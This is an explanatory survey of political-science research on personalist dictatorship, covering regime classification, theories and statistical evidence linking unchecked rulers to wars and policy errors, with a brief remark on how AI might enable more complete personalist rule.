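# Personalist rule, war and catastrophic policy errors, and what AI could change

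## What personalist rule is and what is claimed about it

Personalist rule is dictatorship in which one leader decides policy and hands out the important jobs, and no party, army or council can reliably restrain or remove him. Political scientists usually distinguish it from party and military rule, where the dictator has colleagues who can remove him. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, Idi Amin's Uganda and Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic are standard examples. Scholars have linked personalist regimes to more wars, more attempts to build nuclear weapons and more erratic policy, though the quality of the evidence varies widely across the three links.

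### What the leader controls

Most of this research uses a classification that goes back to the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who in a 1999 article sorted dictatorships by their formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies. Her three main types were rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and rule by a dictator whom neither a strong party nor a unified military restrains. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) extended the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and added monarchies and a few rarer forms. It classifies regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. The ruling party controls them in a party regime, the officer corps in a military regime, and one man and a narrow group around him in a personalist regime.

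A general who has to bargain with the other generals heads a military regime, while one who has jailed or shot them probably heads a personalist one. A rival data set by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland counts a dictatorship as military if the ruler wears or ever wore a uniform, so it puts both generals in the same category. That rule is simpler and easier to replicate, which Geddes and her co-authors grant is a virtue, but it loses the distinction on which the argument about war depends.

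Military and personalist dictatorships differ in whether the regime survives the ruler's fall. According to Geddes and colleagues, military dictators lose office at a rate of roughly 16 to 20% a year, while military regimes collapse at about 13% a year, because officers quite often replace the dictator and keep the regime. In personalist dictatorships the two rates are close together, because the regime usually collapses when the ruler loses office. Some personalist regimes do survive a succession, as Haiti's did when power passed from Duvalier to his son, but this is less common than in other dictatorships.

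A personalist ruler still needs supporters, but the regime is personalist because they can't act together against him. He often keeps his freedom of action by playing several groups of them, including the army, off against each other. Most of the recent writers on personalist rule have Vladimir Putin in mind. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes him eliminating checks from the legislature, the courts, regional governments and civil society, and putting loyalists into the key posts. Brookings' *The rise of personalist rule* calls him probably the least constrained leader in the Kremlin since Stalin, but adds that he is not entirely above the system, because a governing apparatus still anchors him.

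### A matter of degree

Geddes and her co-authors give each regime one label for its whole life. They code the Soviet Union and Communist China as party regimes, even under Stalin and Mao, because both had ruling parties that could at times check the leader. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, dismissed him in 1964. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose typology is discussed below, groups Stalin and Mao with Saddam Hussein as one-man rulers. Neither coding is a mistake, but under the first, whatever Stalin and Mao did abroad counts as the conduct of party regimes.

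The last Shah of Iran is also hard to classify. Geddes and her co-authors class his regime as a monarchy, but they report that he made the basic decisions on domestic politics, foreign policy and oil with a few advisers he had picked himself, which is how a personalist ruler governs.

The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that such types are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive", because each measures a different aspect of a dictatorship. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, review this dispute and side with much of the field in treating personalism as a trait that every dictatorship has to some extent and that can change under a single ruler. They use eight observable signs of it, which Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected for every dictatorship and year in their data.

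Four of the signs concern the party and civilian office:

- the leader makes access to office depend on personal loyalty;
- he created a new support party after taking power;
- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- that committee doesn't exist, or merely approves what he has decided.

The other four concern armed force:

- he personally controls the security apparatus;
- he promotes officers loyal to him or from his own group, or forces the rest to retire;
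- he has set up a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself;
- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Joseph Wright turned these answers into a score between 0 and 1 with an item response model, a method also used to score standardized tests. The signs don't count equally, because the model estimates how personalized a regime typically is before each sign appears and how sharply that sign separates more from less personalized regimes. Weeks's simpler index is the share of "yes" answers to Geddes's original questions. It barely changes within one leader's time in office, as Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out, so it is better for comparing rulers than for following one ruler's rise.

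On Wright's measure, personalism rises quickly in a dictator's first years and levels off after about twenty. New dictators tend to focus more on gaining control of the army than of the party. The results for long-serving leaders need some caution, because the average leader in the data lasts just under nine years, and those still in power after twenty may have lasted because they took control early.

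Personalization is the usual term for the process by which a leader takes power from the other members of the ruling group. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that it should be distinguished from personalist rule, its possible end state. A leader can gather a good deal of power without becoming a personalist ruler, and elected leaders also personalize power.

None of the eight signs concerns foreign policy, so a finding that high scorers fight more would not be true by definition. A weaker circularity is still possible, because coders work from histories, and a historian who knows that a ruler led his country into disaster may be more likely to describe him as unchecked. Geddes and her co-authors tried to limit this by asking their coders for facts, such as how a regime fell, and making the judgements themselves by fixed rules.

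### Weeks's four types

Weeks wanted to explain war in particular, and *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) sorts dictatorships by two questions. The first is whether regime insiders can punish or remove the leader for a bad decision. Where they can, Weeks calls them an elite audience, by analogy with the voters who watch a democratic leader. The second is whether the people who run the regime are civilians or military officers, since officers may be quicker to see force as a reasonable tool. Together, the answers give four types of regime.

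| | Civilians | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders can remove the leader** | Machine: the Soviet Union after Stalin | Junta: Argentina, 1976–1983 |
| **Insiders cannot** | Boss: North Korea under Kim Jong-un | Strongman: Uganda under Idi Amin |

Bosses and strongmen together make up the personalist regimes. Machines correspond roughly to Geddes's party regimes and juntas to her military ones. In the bottom row there is no effective audience, so the second question has to be about the ruler and his circle. Some rulers are hard to place in one column. Saddam Hussein, for example, liked to appear in a field marshal's uniform, but he had risen through the Ba'ath Party and was never a professional soldier. Newspapers use "strongman" much more loosely than Weeks does, for almost any overbearing leader.

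### The three claims

The first claim is that personalist regimes start more wars than other dictatorships do. In a 2018 interview with *On Wisconsin*, Jessica Weeks said that bosses and strongmen start more wars, pick riskier ones and lose much more often, while machines are about as careful as democracies. The comparison with other dictatorships matters because the presence of dictatorships in wars is weak evidence that they cause them. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, opens with the observation that every international war since the end of the First World War has involved at least one dictatorship. But a dictatorship that a democracy invades also counts as "involved", and dictatorships still govern about 40% of the world's countries, so a war without one would be somewhat unusual even if regime type made no difference.

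The second claim is that personalist rulers are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, meaning that they actively try to build them. The claim doesn't cover whether they are more likely to succeed, and a ruler who surrounds himself with loyalists may be quite bad at running a project that needs thousands of competent engineers.

The third claim, that personalist rulers make erratic policy, is the vaguest. Writing for Good Authority after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright put Putin in a line of rulers whose decisions looked "unpredictable and misguided", and Brookings warns of volatile policies that arrive with little notice. The claim mixes two ideas. One is that policy is worse on average, which can be true even if a ruler is perfectly predictable. The other is that policy varies more, with some personalist rulers doing well and others ruining their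 countries. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The importance of personalist rule depends partly on how common it is. According to Frantz and Wright, personalist regimes made up 23% of all dictatorships in 1988 and 40% when they wrote. Some of that rise probably reflects a decline in other kinds of dictatorship, since the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half when the Cold War ended.

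AI has drawn new attention to these claims. Every ruler so far, however unchecked, has needed soldiers willing to shoot, police willing to make arrests and officials willing to collect taxes. These people can refuse, stall, defect or join a coup, and once formal institutions no longer constrain a dictator, the fear of that is a large part of what still does. Governments already use digital tools to watch and censor their populations. AI systems that could do the work of officials and soldiers might also let a leader do without many of them. Personalist rule might then become more common, or more complete than in any historical case. The record of past personalist rulers would be the obvious guide to what to expect, though it might be an imperfect one.

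### Disputes, dyad-years and ratios

Wars between states are too rare for most statistical work, so researchers mostly count militarized interstate disputes instead. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the standard data set, covers 1816 to 2014 and defines a dispute as a case in which one state explicitly directs "the threat, display or use of military force short of war" at another. A dispute may be as minor as a warning shot at a trawler. Game Theory 101's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs)*, a teaching page, reports 2,586 disputes up to 2010 and says that the vast majority ended within a few days.

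Suppose Norland and Sudland are neighbours. In March 1985 Norland moves tanks up to the border and threatens to cross. Sudland shells a customs post in reply, and two days later both sides withdraw. The pair Norland–Sudland in 1985 is one *dyad-year*, and it contains one dispute. Norland is the *initiator* because it was the first to threaten, show or use force. It would still be the initiator if Sudland had provoked the dispute by damming Norland's river, since the term doesn't assign blame. Many studies also split each pair by direction, with Norland towards Sudland as one observation and Sudland towards Norland as another, so that each state is counted as a possible initiator.

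This way of counting produces enormous samples, but their size is somewhat misleading because one leader can account for thousands of observations. Gaddafi ruled for 42 years in a world of some 150 other states, so he alone could supply around 6,000 directed dyad-years. The dispute list also has problems. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, checked it against the project's own coding rules and recommended dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, some because they contained no codable military incident. Small differences in dispute counts are therefore weak evidence.

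Studies usually report results as ratios. Suppose there are 20 initiations in 1,000 directed dyad-years with a personalist regime as the possible initiator, and 10 in 1,000 with a machine. The odds of initiation are 20 to 980 for personalist regimes and 10 to 990 for machines. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 2. For events this rare, that means initiation is about twice as likely. When events are common, the same odds ratio reflects a smaller relative increase, such as a rise in probability from 50% to 67%. In this example, personalist regimes initiated nothing in 980 of their 1,000 dyad-years.

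A *hazard ratio* suits things that a state starts only once, such as a nuclear weapons programme. For each year, the researcher calculates what share of the states that haven't yet started one do so. If 3 in 1,000 machines without a programme start one in a typical year, and 6 in 1,000 personalist regimes do, the hazard ratio is 2. At those rates, about 6% of the machines and about 11% of the personalist regimes would start a programme within twenty years. The risk is nearly twice as high for personalist regimes, but almost nine in ten of them would still not have started one.

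## Theories of why a ruler without checks would fight more and err more

An odds ratio can show that personalist regimes start more disputes than machines do, but several different explanations would produce the same ratio. Each has to account for why leaders fight when war destroys lives and money that the two sides could have kept, which means there is usually a settlement both would prefer to a war with the same result. Egorov and Sonin (2026) point out in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that most analysts who reasoned this way before February 2022 took Russia's threats against Ukraine for a bluff.

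The usual explanation is that the ruler makes the decision, and he may escape harm that his country can't, or be badly wrong about the odds. *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, a statistical study of what keeps leaders in office, found that war doesn't always leave the leader himself worse off, and that how much it helps or hurts him depends heavily on his country's institutions.

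### Weeks's four reasons

Jessica Weeks gives four reasons why a boss or a strongman would fight more than the leader of a machine. To distinguish them, suppose a country has an even chance of winning a war. It gains 10 if it wins, loses 10 if it is defeated, and loses another 4 from the fighting either way. On average the country loses 4, so a leader who personally bore all these gains and losses would stay at peace.

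Weeks built her typology around whether a leader faces an elite audience. A machine leader's colleagues have reason to dismiss him if he loses a war or starts a foolish one, because they suffer for it too. A boss has no colleagues who can dismiss him, so he may lose only 1 if he is defeated. The war is then worth 0.5 to him (half of 10, minus half of 1, minus 4).

A personalist ruler may also keep more of the gains from war and bear less of the harm. Victory can bring him glory, and land or oil money to share among his supporters, while conscripts do the fighting and taxpayers fund it. If he has an even chance of winning, victory is worth 12 to him and he loses nothing from the fighting itself, he gains 1 on average even if he would still lose the full 10 in a defeat.

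Weeks's point about the rulers' backgrounds concerns what they believe rather than what they lose by fighting. Many of them reached power through a coup, a revolution or the murder of rivals, and someone with that history may conclude that force works and that opponents never keep a bargain. Peace then looks worse to him than it is. If he thinks that a neighbour left alone will attack sooner or later, he may value peace at −5 and so prefer to fight, at an average loss of 4.

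Finally, the people around him are afraid to contradict him. They owe him their jobs and sometimes their lives, so a general who thinks the army isn't ready has little reason to say so. A ruler who would bear every cost of the same war himself will still expect to gain 2 from it if his staff have persuaded him that his chance of winning is 80%.

Each of these would lead to more wars, but their other implications differ. If the missing audience is the cause, rulers should usually stay in office after losing a war, and a leader should become more warlike after he purges his colleagues. If faith in force is the cause, how warlike a ruler is should depend on his own beliefs. An ex-guerrilla whom a strong party can restrain would still be keener on war than his colleagues, and Kim Jong-un, who inherited his position, should be less warlike than his grandfather, a former guerrilla commander.

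If a ruler without checks fights more because he gains privately from war, his choices should depend on who bears the losses. He would be more willing to send conscripts from a remote province than the guard unit that protects his palace. He would also avoid wars that threatened his own capital or income, even if his insiders could do little to him.

If frightened subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear, he should lose wars that he confidently expected to win. A ruler whom nobody can punish may also lose often, because he accepts poor odds, but he knows that they are poor. A ruler's private papers could in principle show which explanation fits, although rulers probably don't often write down honest estimates. Flattery needn't encourage war. If a ruler wants peace, his subordinates would tell him that his neighbour is harmless, and he might then fail to prepare for an attack.

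False reports would damage domestic policy too, because officials who hide the state of the army will probably hide the state of the harvest. The missing audience also matters there, since nobody can dismiss the ruler for a famine. Faith in force and gains from victory have much less to do with harvests, so a finding that personalist rulers make unusually bad economic policy would be some evidence that the important causes are Weeks's other two, false reports and the missing audience.

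The four theories are hard to separate in practice because the same ruler often fits all of them. A ruler who has killed his rivals has shown that he believes in violence, and he has also removed his elite audience and frightened his staff.

Juntas are an intermediate case. Their leaders, like those of machines, face an elite audience of colleagues who can remove them, but in a junta those colleagues are officers, so Weeks expects juntas to fight more than machines do.

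An elite audience could also push a leader into war. Insiders who would punish him for losing may also punish him for backing down, while a ruler who doesn't answer to them can retreat. An old counterargument to the point about private costs comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who described dictators as "stationary bandits" who settle in one place and tax it for life, and so have reason to keep it prosperous. A ruler who treats the national income as his own may feel the cost of a ruined economy more than an elected leader with four years in office.

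### What defeat does to a ruler

Weeks's argument depends most on the claim that a personalist ruler has little to lose from defeat in war, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Goemans (2008) argues in *Which Way Out?* that how a leader loses office significantly affects what happens to him afterwards. A leader who leaves by regular means, such as losing an election, can usually go home, while one removed irregularly, such as by a coup, may face exile, prison or death. Personalist rulers seldom have a regular way out, and their regimes usually collapse with them.

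So a ruler's fear of defeat depends on both how likely he is to lose office and what would happen to him if he did. Suppose a defeated machine leader has a 50% chance of losing his job, which he would count as a loss of 2. A defeated boss has only a 10% chance of losing his, but he would probably die if he did, which he counts as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 1 for the machine leader and 2 for the boss, so the boss has more to fear from defeat even though he is much less likely to be removed. For Weeks to be right, the boss's chance of removal has to be low enough to make up for how much worse removal would be for him.

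That fear might make him cautious. *Leaders and Conflict*, the University of Rochester's summary of Goemans's research project, reports that leaders who lose office after losing a war suffer a significantly worse fate than leaders who hadn't fought one. It rejects the old assumption that a leader who is about to lose office can gamble on war because victory might save him and defeat can only cost him a job he was losing anyway. The project also found that leaders start conflicts when they are secure in office, not when they are in danger, as Chiozza and Goemans had reported earlier in *Peace Through Insecurity*. This gives Weeks's theory some support, since her rulers are supposed to be secure. But it also suggests that the threat of punishment deters leaders from war, and personalist rulers probably face some of the worst punishments.

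*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) presents a formal model of bargaining in which a leader makes concessions more readily the less the outcome affects his hold on office and the less he would suffer after losing it. A ruler who thinks a humiliating settlement will get him killed will refuse terms that a prime minister who can retire safely could accept. The same fear could make him slower both to start a conflict and to end one. Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts which kinds of dictatorship become involved in wars, but those states did not necessarily start them.

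How a leader expects to lose office may matter more than how soon. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict*, argue that a leader who expects to leave through an election has little to gain and much to lose from a conflict, while the reverse is true of one who expects a coup or a revolution. Such a leader probably faces exile or death anyway, and a war might rally support or let him send disloyal units to a distant front. This needn't contradict the finding that insecure leaders start fewer conflicts, because many insecure leaders fear nothing worse than an election.

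Weeks would expect a personalist ruler to be most dangerous once he has purged everyone who could remove him, whereas Chiozza and Goemans would expect him to be most dangerous while he still fears a coup.

### Long rule and weak armies

*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith 2025) gives a reason to think that a leader's security in office is the greater danger. Its model belongs to selectorate theory, which classifies regimes by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in office and how large a pool he can choose them from. A dictator needs few, so he can give each of them generous private goods, which are benefits that only supporters get. When he is new, though, they can't be sure that he will keep them. Over the years he replaces the ones he dislikes, and those who remain become confident that the benefits will continue. Their loyalty grows until he can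 lose a dispute and stay in power. The paper's example is Saddam Hussein, whose core supporters stayed loyal after his defeat over Kuwait and crushed the uprisings at home.

In the same model, money the ruler spends on supporters is unavailable for diplomacy and the army, but it buys him more security the longer he has been in power. He therefore starts more disputes as time passes and puts less effort into them. This would explain why such rulers lose even when no one has misinformed them.

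Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the model on disputes among 178 states between 1840 and 2014. New leaders were similarly unlikely to be involved in disputes whether they needed few supporters or many. The rate then rose with time in office for autocrats and fell slightly for democratic leaders. This is evidence about dictators in general, because juntas and machines also depend on small groups of supporters. Rulers who last for decades may have been unusual from the start. Bak (2020) divides a dictator's rule into early power struggles, consolidation and decline, and argues that conflict is most likely during consolidation.

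A personalist ruler may also have a weaker army to attack with. The army is the institution best able to overthrow him, so he has reason to promote officers for loyalty, set up rival forces to watch them and underfund the regular units. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general he can find and then disciplines him by underfunding the army.

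A ruler who knows his army is weak should start fewer wars, particularly against strong neighbours. He would be much less restrained about threats and border incidents, which need only a few soldiers but still count as militarized disputes. Personalist regimes could therefore have many disputes but relatively few wars. But if nobody dares to tell the ruler how weak the army is, he may attack anyway and lose.

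### Why a ruler might prefer a worse adviser

Weeks attributes bad advice to advisers' fear, while Egorov and Sonin start from the ruler's fear of advisers. A competent adviser is also better able to betray the ruler, so a ruler may have to choose between competence and loyalty. Egorov and Sonin cite studies of appointments in China and Kenya as evidence that this loyalty–competence trade-off exists in practice. Their March 2026 paper combines the trade-off with repression and describes a "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad decisions make each other worse.

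In the model, a ruler challenged by a rival is vulnerable with probability q. If she is vulnerable, she falls unless she adopts a safe policy, which lowers her payoff by C. This policy might be a large concession to a rebellious province. If she isn't vulnerable, she survives whatever she does, and the safe policy is a waste. She can't tell which situation she is in, so she appoints an adviser who investigates and gets the answer right with probability θ, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

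If the adviser always tells the truth and the ruler follows his advice, she falls only when she is vulnerable and he has missed it, which has probability q(1 − θ). With q = 0.2, her risk of falling is 1% with an able adviser (θ = 0.95) and 8% with a weak one (θ = 0.6), so no ruler would choose the weak one.

But the adviser may lie. If he sees danger and reports it, the ruler chooses the safe policy, survives and pays him a wage w. If he hides the danger and says that all is well, she may fall, in which case the new ruler gives him a reward R that depends on how close he is to the opposition. If she survives, she finds out what he saw and imposes a punishment of size π. The ruler knows how able the adviser is but doesn't know his R.

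Hiding danger from the ruler is a better gamble for an able adviser because his judgment is more reliable. With q = 0.2, the ruler really is vulnerable 83% of the time when an able adviser sees danger, but only 27% of the time when a weak one does. If the weak adviser hides the danger he sees, the ruler will probably survive and punish him.

Egorov and Sonin's first proposition makes this exact. An adviser who has seen danger lies only if his reward would be larger than

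R* = w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ).

The threshold R* falls as θ rises, so a more able adviser will betray the ruler for a smaller reward. If the punishment is twice the wage, the able adviser in the example lies for any reward above about 1.6 times his wage, while the weak one needs more than 9 times his. Both become more loyal if the wage or punishment increases, and less loyal if q increases.

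Write L for the probability that an adviser who has seen danger hides it. The ruler's position then depends on two quantities:

Risk of falling = q(1 − θ) + qθL

Chance of paying for the safe policy = [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)](1 − L)

Suppose that, given the rewards on offer, the able adviser hides danger 75% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time.

| | Able adviser (θ = 0.95) | Weak adviser (θ = 0.6) |
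|---|---|---|
| Risk of falling if he never lies | 1% | 8% |
| Risk of falling when he may lie | 15.25% | 9.2% |
| Chance that she pays for the safe policy | 5.75% | 39.6% |

The weak adviser is now safer, but his many false alarms also add to the ruler's losses. Suppose losing power would be a loss of 100 for her and the safe policy a loss of 17. Her average loss is about 16.2 with the able adviser and 15.9 with the weak one, so she picks the weak one. It would be 17 if she always took the safe policy and 20 if she never did. If losing power were a loss of only 90, she would pick the able adviser, because her average loss would be 14.7 with him and 15.0 with the weak one.

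Egorov and Sonin's second proposition generalizes that switch. A ruler appoints a less able adviser when she has more to lose if she loses office, and an abler one when the safe policy requires a greater sacrifice.

### How repression raises the stakes

After each contest, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. A dead rival can't challenge the ruler again, and there is some chance that nobody replaces him in the next period. But killing him gives the ruler a reputation as a killer, which gives whoever defeats her later a reason to kill her too.

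Without that reputation, losing power may not be so bad. Egorov and Sonin note that of 54 leaders of Mexico in the nineteenth century, 17 held office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned to power at least five times. A ruler who might be back in two years can risk having an able adviser, but one who expects to die if she loses power wants a loyal adviser, even if he is often wrong.

The remaining propositions describe where this leads:

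- A winner who has killed before always kills a loser who hasn't, since she has no reputation left to protect. A winner with a clean record kills a loser who has killed, provided he isn't likely to die soon of natural causes.
- There is always an equilibrium in which every winner kills. If a ruler expects to die on losing power whatever she does, mercy gains her nothing. For some values of the parameters, there is also an equilibrium without killing, and another in which rulers spare each other for a while until someone doesn't.
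- Advisers are at least as able in the equilibrium without killing as in the mixed one, and at least as able in the mixed one as where everyone kills. Except in the equilibrium without killing, repression that is better at preventing new challenges leads to less able advisers.

Egorov and Sonin infer from this how a dictatorship typically develops. A new ruler may have brilliant people around her. If her hold on power weakens, or she turns to repression, she replaces them with loyal mediocrities and policy gets worse. Francisco Franco appointed competent economic reformers in the late 1950s, after some twenty years in power, but his case may still fit the model because repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then.

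### How far the model reaches

In the model, repression leads to worse advice, but not necessarily to disaster. Egorov and Sonin write that a ruler with a bad reputation has a higher probability of a "fatal policy mistake", but their formula implies a lower probability for any given challenge. When the stakes rise, the ruler values survival more and accepts more wasted spending to secure it. In the example, switching to the weak adviser cut her risk of falling from about 15% to about 9%.

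The ruler does make more mistakes overall with the weak adviser, choosing wrongly in 38% of contests compared with about 16% with the able one. Nearly all her mistakes with the able adviser are risks taken when she is vulnerable, while about three-quarters of those with the weak adviser are needless precautions. Repeatedly taking needless precautions is bad governance, but it doesn't much resemble invading a neighbour.

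Egorov and Sonin say that theirs isn't a theory of war, and they discuss the connection to war without modeling it mathematically. Their ruler chooses advisers with struggles over power in mind, but the same people also advise her on wars and farming, where they have no reason to betray her. Only their ability matters there, so the figures for honest advisers apply again, and the weak adviser leads her into disaster in 8% of cases, compared with 1% for the able one. This is plausible, and it fits their view that history's disastrous decisions came from inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, rather than from treason. But it assumes that she can't keep loyal but mediocre advisers for palace politics and able experts for everything else.

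The model also assumes that wages and punishments are fixed, so the ruler can't buy an able adviser's loyalty with higher pay, although the formula for R* implies that this would work. It assumes that advisers serve for only one period, which leaves no time to build trust, and that ability is unrelated to closeness to the opposition. The effect would be stronger if abler people tended to be closer to the opposition, and weaker if they owed their careers to the ruler. Finally, the model assumes that the adviser lies only because he hopes for something from the next regime, and an AI adviser might not have that hope.

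Advice must also be worth having. Egorov and Sonin assume that the safe policy costs less than q times what the ruler stands to lose, and that at least one adviser is good enough that relying on him is better than always choosing the safe policy. In the two-adviser example, the safe policy's cost has to lie between about 15% and 20% of the stakes, a fairly narrow range, but they prove that the conditions hold across a region of parameter values, not just for one combination. They also conclude that a ruler with two advisers instead of one can appoint abler people, because each adviser is less sure that a lie will bring her down, but that higher stakes still lead her to choose weaker ones.

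Egorov and Sonin attribute a ruler's mistakes to fear of losing office, while Weeks attributes them to the absence of that fear. Both could be true of the same ruler if his colleagues can't dismiss him for a bad decision but someone might still kill him. The two theories apply to different sets of regimes, however. Egorov and Sonin's examples of unforced errors include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands, but Weeks doesn't classify the junta as personalist. If repression and fear cause the errors, a frightened and repressive junta should make the same kinds of mistakes as a personalist ruler.

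### Lies that accumulate

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the mathematician Putkaradze (2024) models advisers who lie because they are afraid to report bad news. The ruler has a target, such as a level of steel output. The gap between actual output and the plan is v, and the distortion the advisers add is e, so the ruler sees v − e. If output is 10 below plan and the advisers hide 7 of it, he sees a shortfall of 3 and sends only enough workers to fix that.

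Two equations describe how these change over time:

dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW

de = −k·g(e, v)dt

In the first equation, α is how quickly the ruler's orders take effect, and σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather. In the second equation, k is how quickly lying grows, and g depends on how badly things are going. Putkaradze assumes that g is never negative, so an adviser who has hidden part of a shortfall can't reveal it later. If he reported a shortfall of 3 last month and admits to 10 this month, he has either lied or presided over a collapse, and admitting either could endanger him.

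In the simulations, a new ruler does well at first. His advisers haven't begun to lie, and the gap shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in roughly the first year. Then a run of bad luck produces a shortfall, the advisers hide some of it, and the ruler corrects too little. The remaining shortfall gives them more to hide. After about twelve years, the gap is several times larger than when he took power. The ruler notices little of this because the lies grow almost as fast as the shortfall, so the gap he sees stays small. Making his control ten times stronger only about halves the later deterioration.

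The timing in Putkaradze's model comes from assumptions, not from data on dictators. He assumes that an order takes about two months to have an effect. For the growth of lying, he takes the eight to ten years within which most democracies replace their leaders as a sign of how long corruption needs to set in, and assumes that an error grows a hundredfold in eight years. He also fits the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but a model with adjustable parameters can fit one declining series fairly easily.

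The assumption that lies never shrink matters more. When Putkaradze instead lets advisers quietly correct small distortions, with ordinary fluctuations hiding the corrections, the system usually becomes stable. Several shocks in quick succession can still push it into decline. He doubts that a dictator would have advisers skilful enough to do this, because dictators also select for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin's model provides a reason for that doubt.

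In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler knows exactly how often each kind of adviser lies and allows for it when she appoints one. In Putkaradze's model, the ruler believes every report for decades, even though the reports always show the country only slightly behind plan while it has no bread. Real rulers probably suspect that their reports are too rosy but don't know by how much, and they may use the secret police or rival ministries to check.

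Putkaradze's equations are not specific to dictatorship, and a large company whose staff fear the chief executive could behave the same way. A personalist regime would differ mainly in having no free press or parliament to expose the lies, and no regular change of leader to clear them out. A ruler could replace his advisers, which should reset the distortion to zero because new advisers have no old lies to defend. But if he purges the old ones, their replacements will have even more reason to fear him and may start lying sooner.

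## Comparisons across countries: which regimes start disputes and wars

Most statistical studies of personalist regimes and conflict use Geddes's regime types and data on militarized disputes since 1945, so the same rulers and many of the same disputes recur across them. Agreement among five of these studies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones. Their disagreements usually come from differences in how they classify regimes or adjust for the regions those regimes were in.

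### Which side started it

*Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry, 2002) examines whether dictatorships of the same kind avoid fighting each other, as democracies mostly do. It compares pairs of personalist, military and single-party regimes since 1945. No two personalist dictators had gone to war with each other in that period, and neither had two military regimes, but some single-party regimes had fought each other.

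The absence of wars between personalist rulers is weak evidence that they are less likely to fight each other. Suppose there were 20 personalist regimes in a typical year. They would form 190 pairs, or about 10,000 dyad-years over half a century. At a rate of one war per 10,000 dyad-years, we would expect about one war between personalist regimes in the whole period, with a better than one in three chance of none. Disputes give a better test because they are much more common than wars. Two personalist regimes were no less likely to have a dispute than two regimes of different kinds. Two single-party regimes were less likely to have one, even though a few such pairs had gone to war.

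Peceny and colleagues also found that pairs of a democracy and a personalist dictatorship were especially prone to disputes, and they concluded that the democracies were starting them. Their data couldn't show this, because it recorded whether a pair had a dispute but not who started it. In *Identifying the Culprit*, Reiter and Stam (2003) looked separately at whether each side challenged the other. They confirmed that these pairs were unusually prone to conflict, but found that the personalist regimes were challenging the democracies, not the reverse.

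Reiter and Stam found the same asymmetry for the other two types of dictatorship, military and single-party regimes, which were also more likely to challenge democracies than democracies were to challenge them. The pattern therefore seems to hold for dictatorships in general, although it is often read as evidence against personalist rulers in particular.

In their reply, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) accepted that it matters which side starts a dispute, and applied the method to a comparison that separates personalist regimes from single-party ones. The stronger result was that single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with personalist regimes than was normal for other pairs. Personalist regimes were "somewhat more likely" to start disputes with single-party regimes.

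*The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) extended the comparison to every combination of Geddes's types, including hybrids such as regimes run by both a party and the army. Single-party regimes started fewer disputes with many of the other types and were targeted less often by other dictatorships. Personalist regimes started more disputes and were targeted more often.

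The last part of that result is awkward for a theory about reckless rulers. Perhaps neighbours attack personalist regimes more because their rulers provoke them, which would make the rulers indirectly responsible. But neighbours might also attack because a ruler afraid of coups has kept his army weak, or because personalist regimes tend to be in regions where all countries fight more. If the region is the cause, the ruler may not be responsible for the conflicts he starts either.

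The finding that single-party regimes are peaceful has held up fairly well. Perry's doctoral dissertation, *Credible Autocracies* (2021), used updated data and found that two party-dominant regimes come into conflict about as often as two democracies do. Perry adds that scholars agree very little on which features of a dictatorship make it peaceful.

### Personalism or military rule

By the mid-2000s, researchers had proposed two features that might explain which regimes start disputes and wars: how far a ruler's colleagues could restrain him, and whether the regime relied on soldiers or on a party.

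Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued for the second in 2006, in a study of disputes between 1950 and 1992. They divided regimes into the same four types that Weeks later used, but built the division from different data. According to the summary in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016), they argued that a ruling party gives a dictator a way to control society and keep the elite together. A military regime usually has no such organization and relies on repression, so its rulers are less secure and start conflicts abroad to rally support at home. In this account, it matters little whether colleagues can restrain the leader. Strongmen and juntas should therefore start more disputes than bosses and machines, and Lai and Slater reported that they did. They also thought that the ruler's background was unimportant, because civilian governments controlled by officers were as conflict-prone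 as governments that officers led directly.

Weeks disagreed on almost every point. She argued that domestic crises serious enough to tempt a ruler into a diversionary war are too rare to explain a regime's general level of conflict. She attributed the extra aggression of juntas to officers' readiness to use force. In a personalist regime, she expected a military background to make little difference because the ruler is likely to be violent anyway. She predicted that strongmen would be the most aggressive, bosses slightly less so, then juntas, and that machines would be much less aggressive than juntas.

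Her tests used directed dyad-years. *Strongmen and Straw Men* reports large differences among dictatorships, with machines no more belligerent overall than democracies. The finding about machines is the one most often quoted from the article. It shows that a dictatorship needn't be aggressive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a ruler without checks is more aggressive than a junta. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online course text that reanalyses her data, omits her hypothesis comparing juntas with the two personalist types, on the grounds that her own discussion of it was so uncertain.

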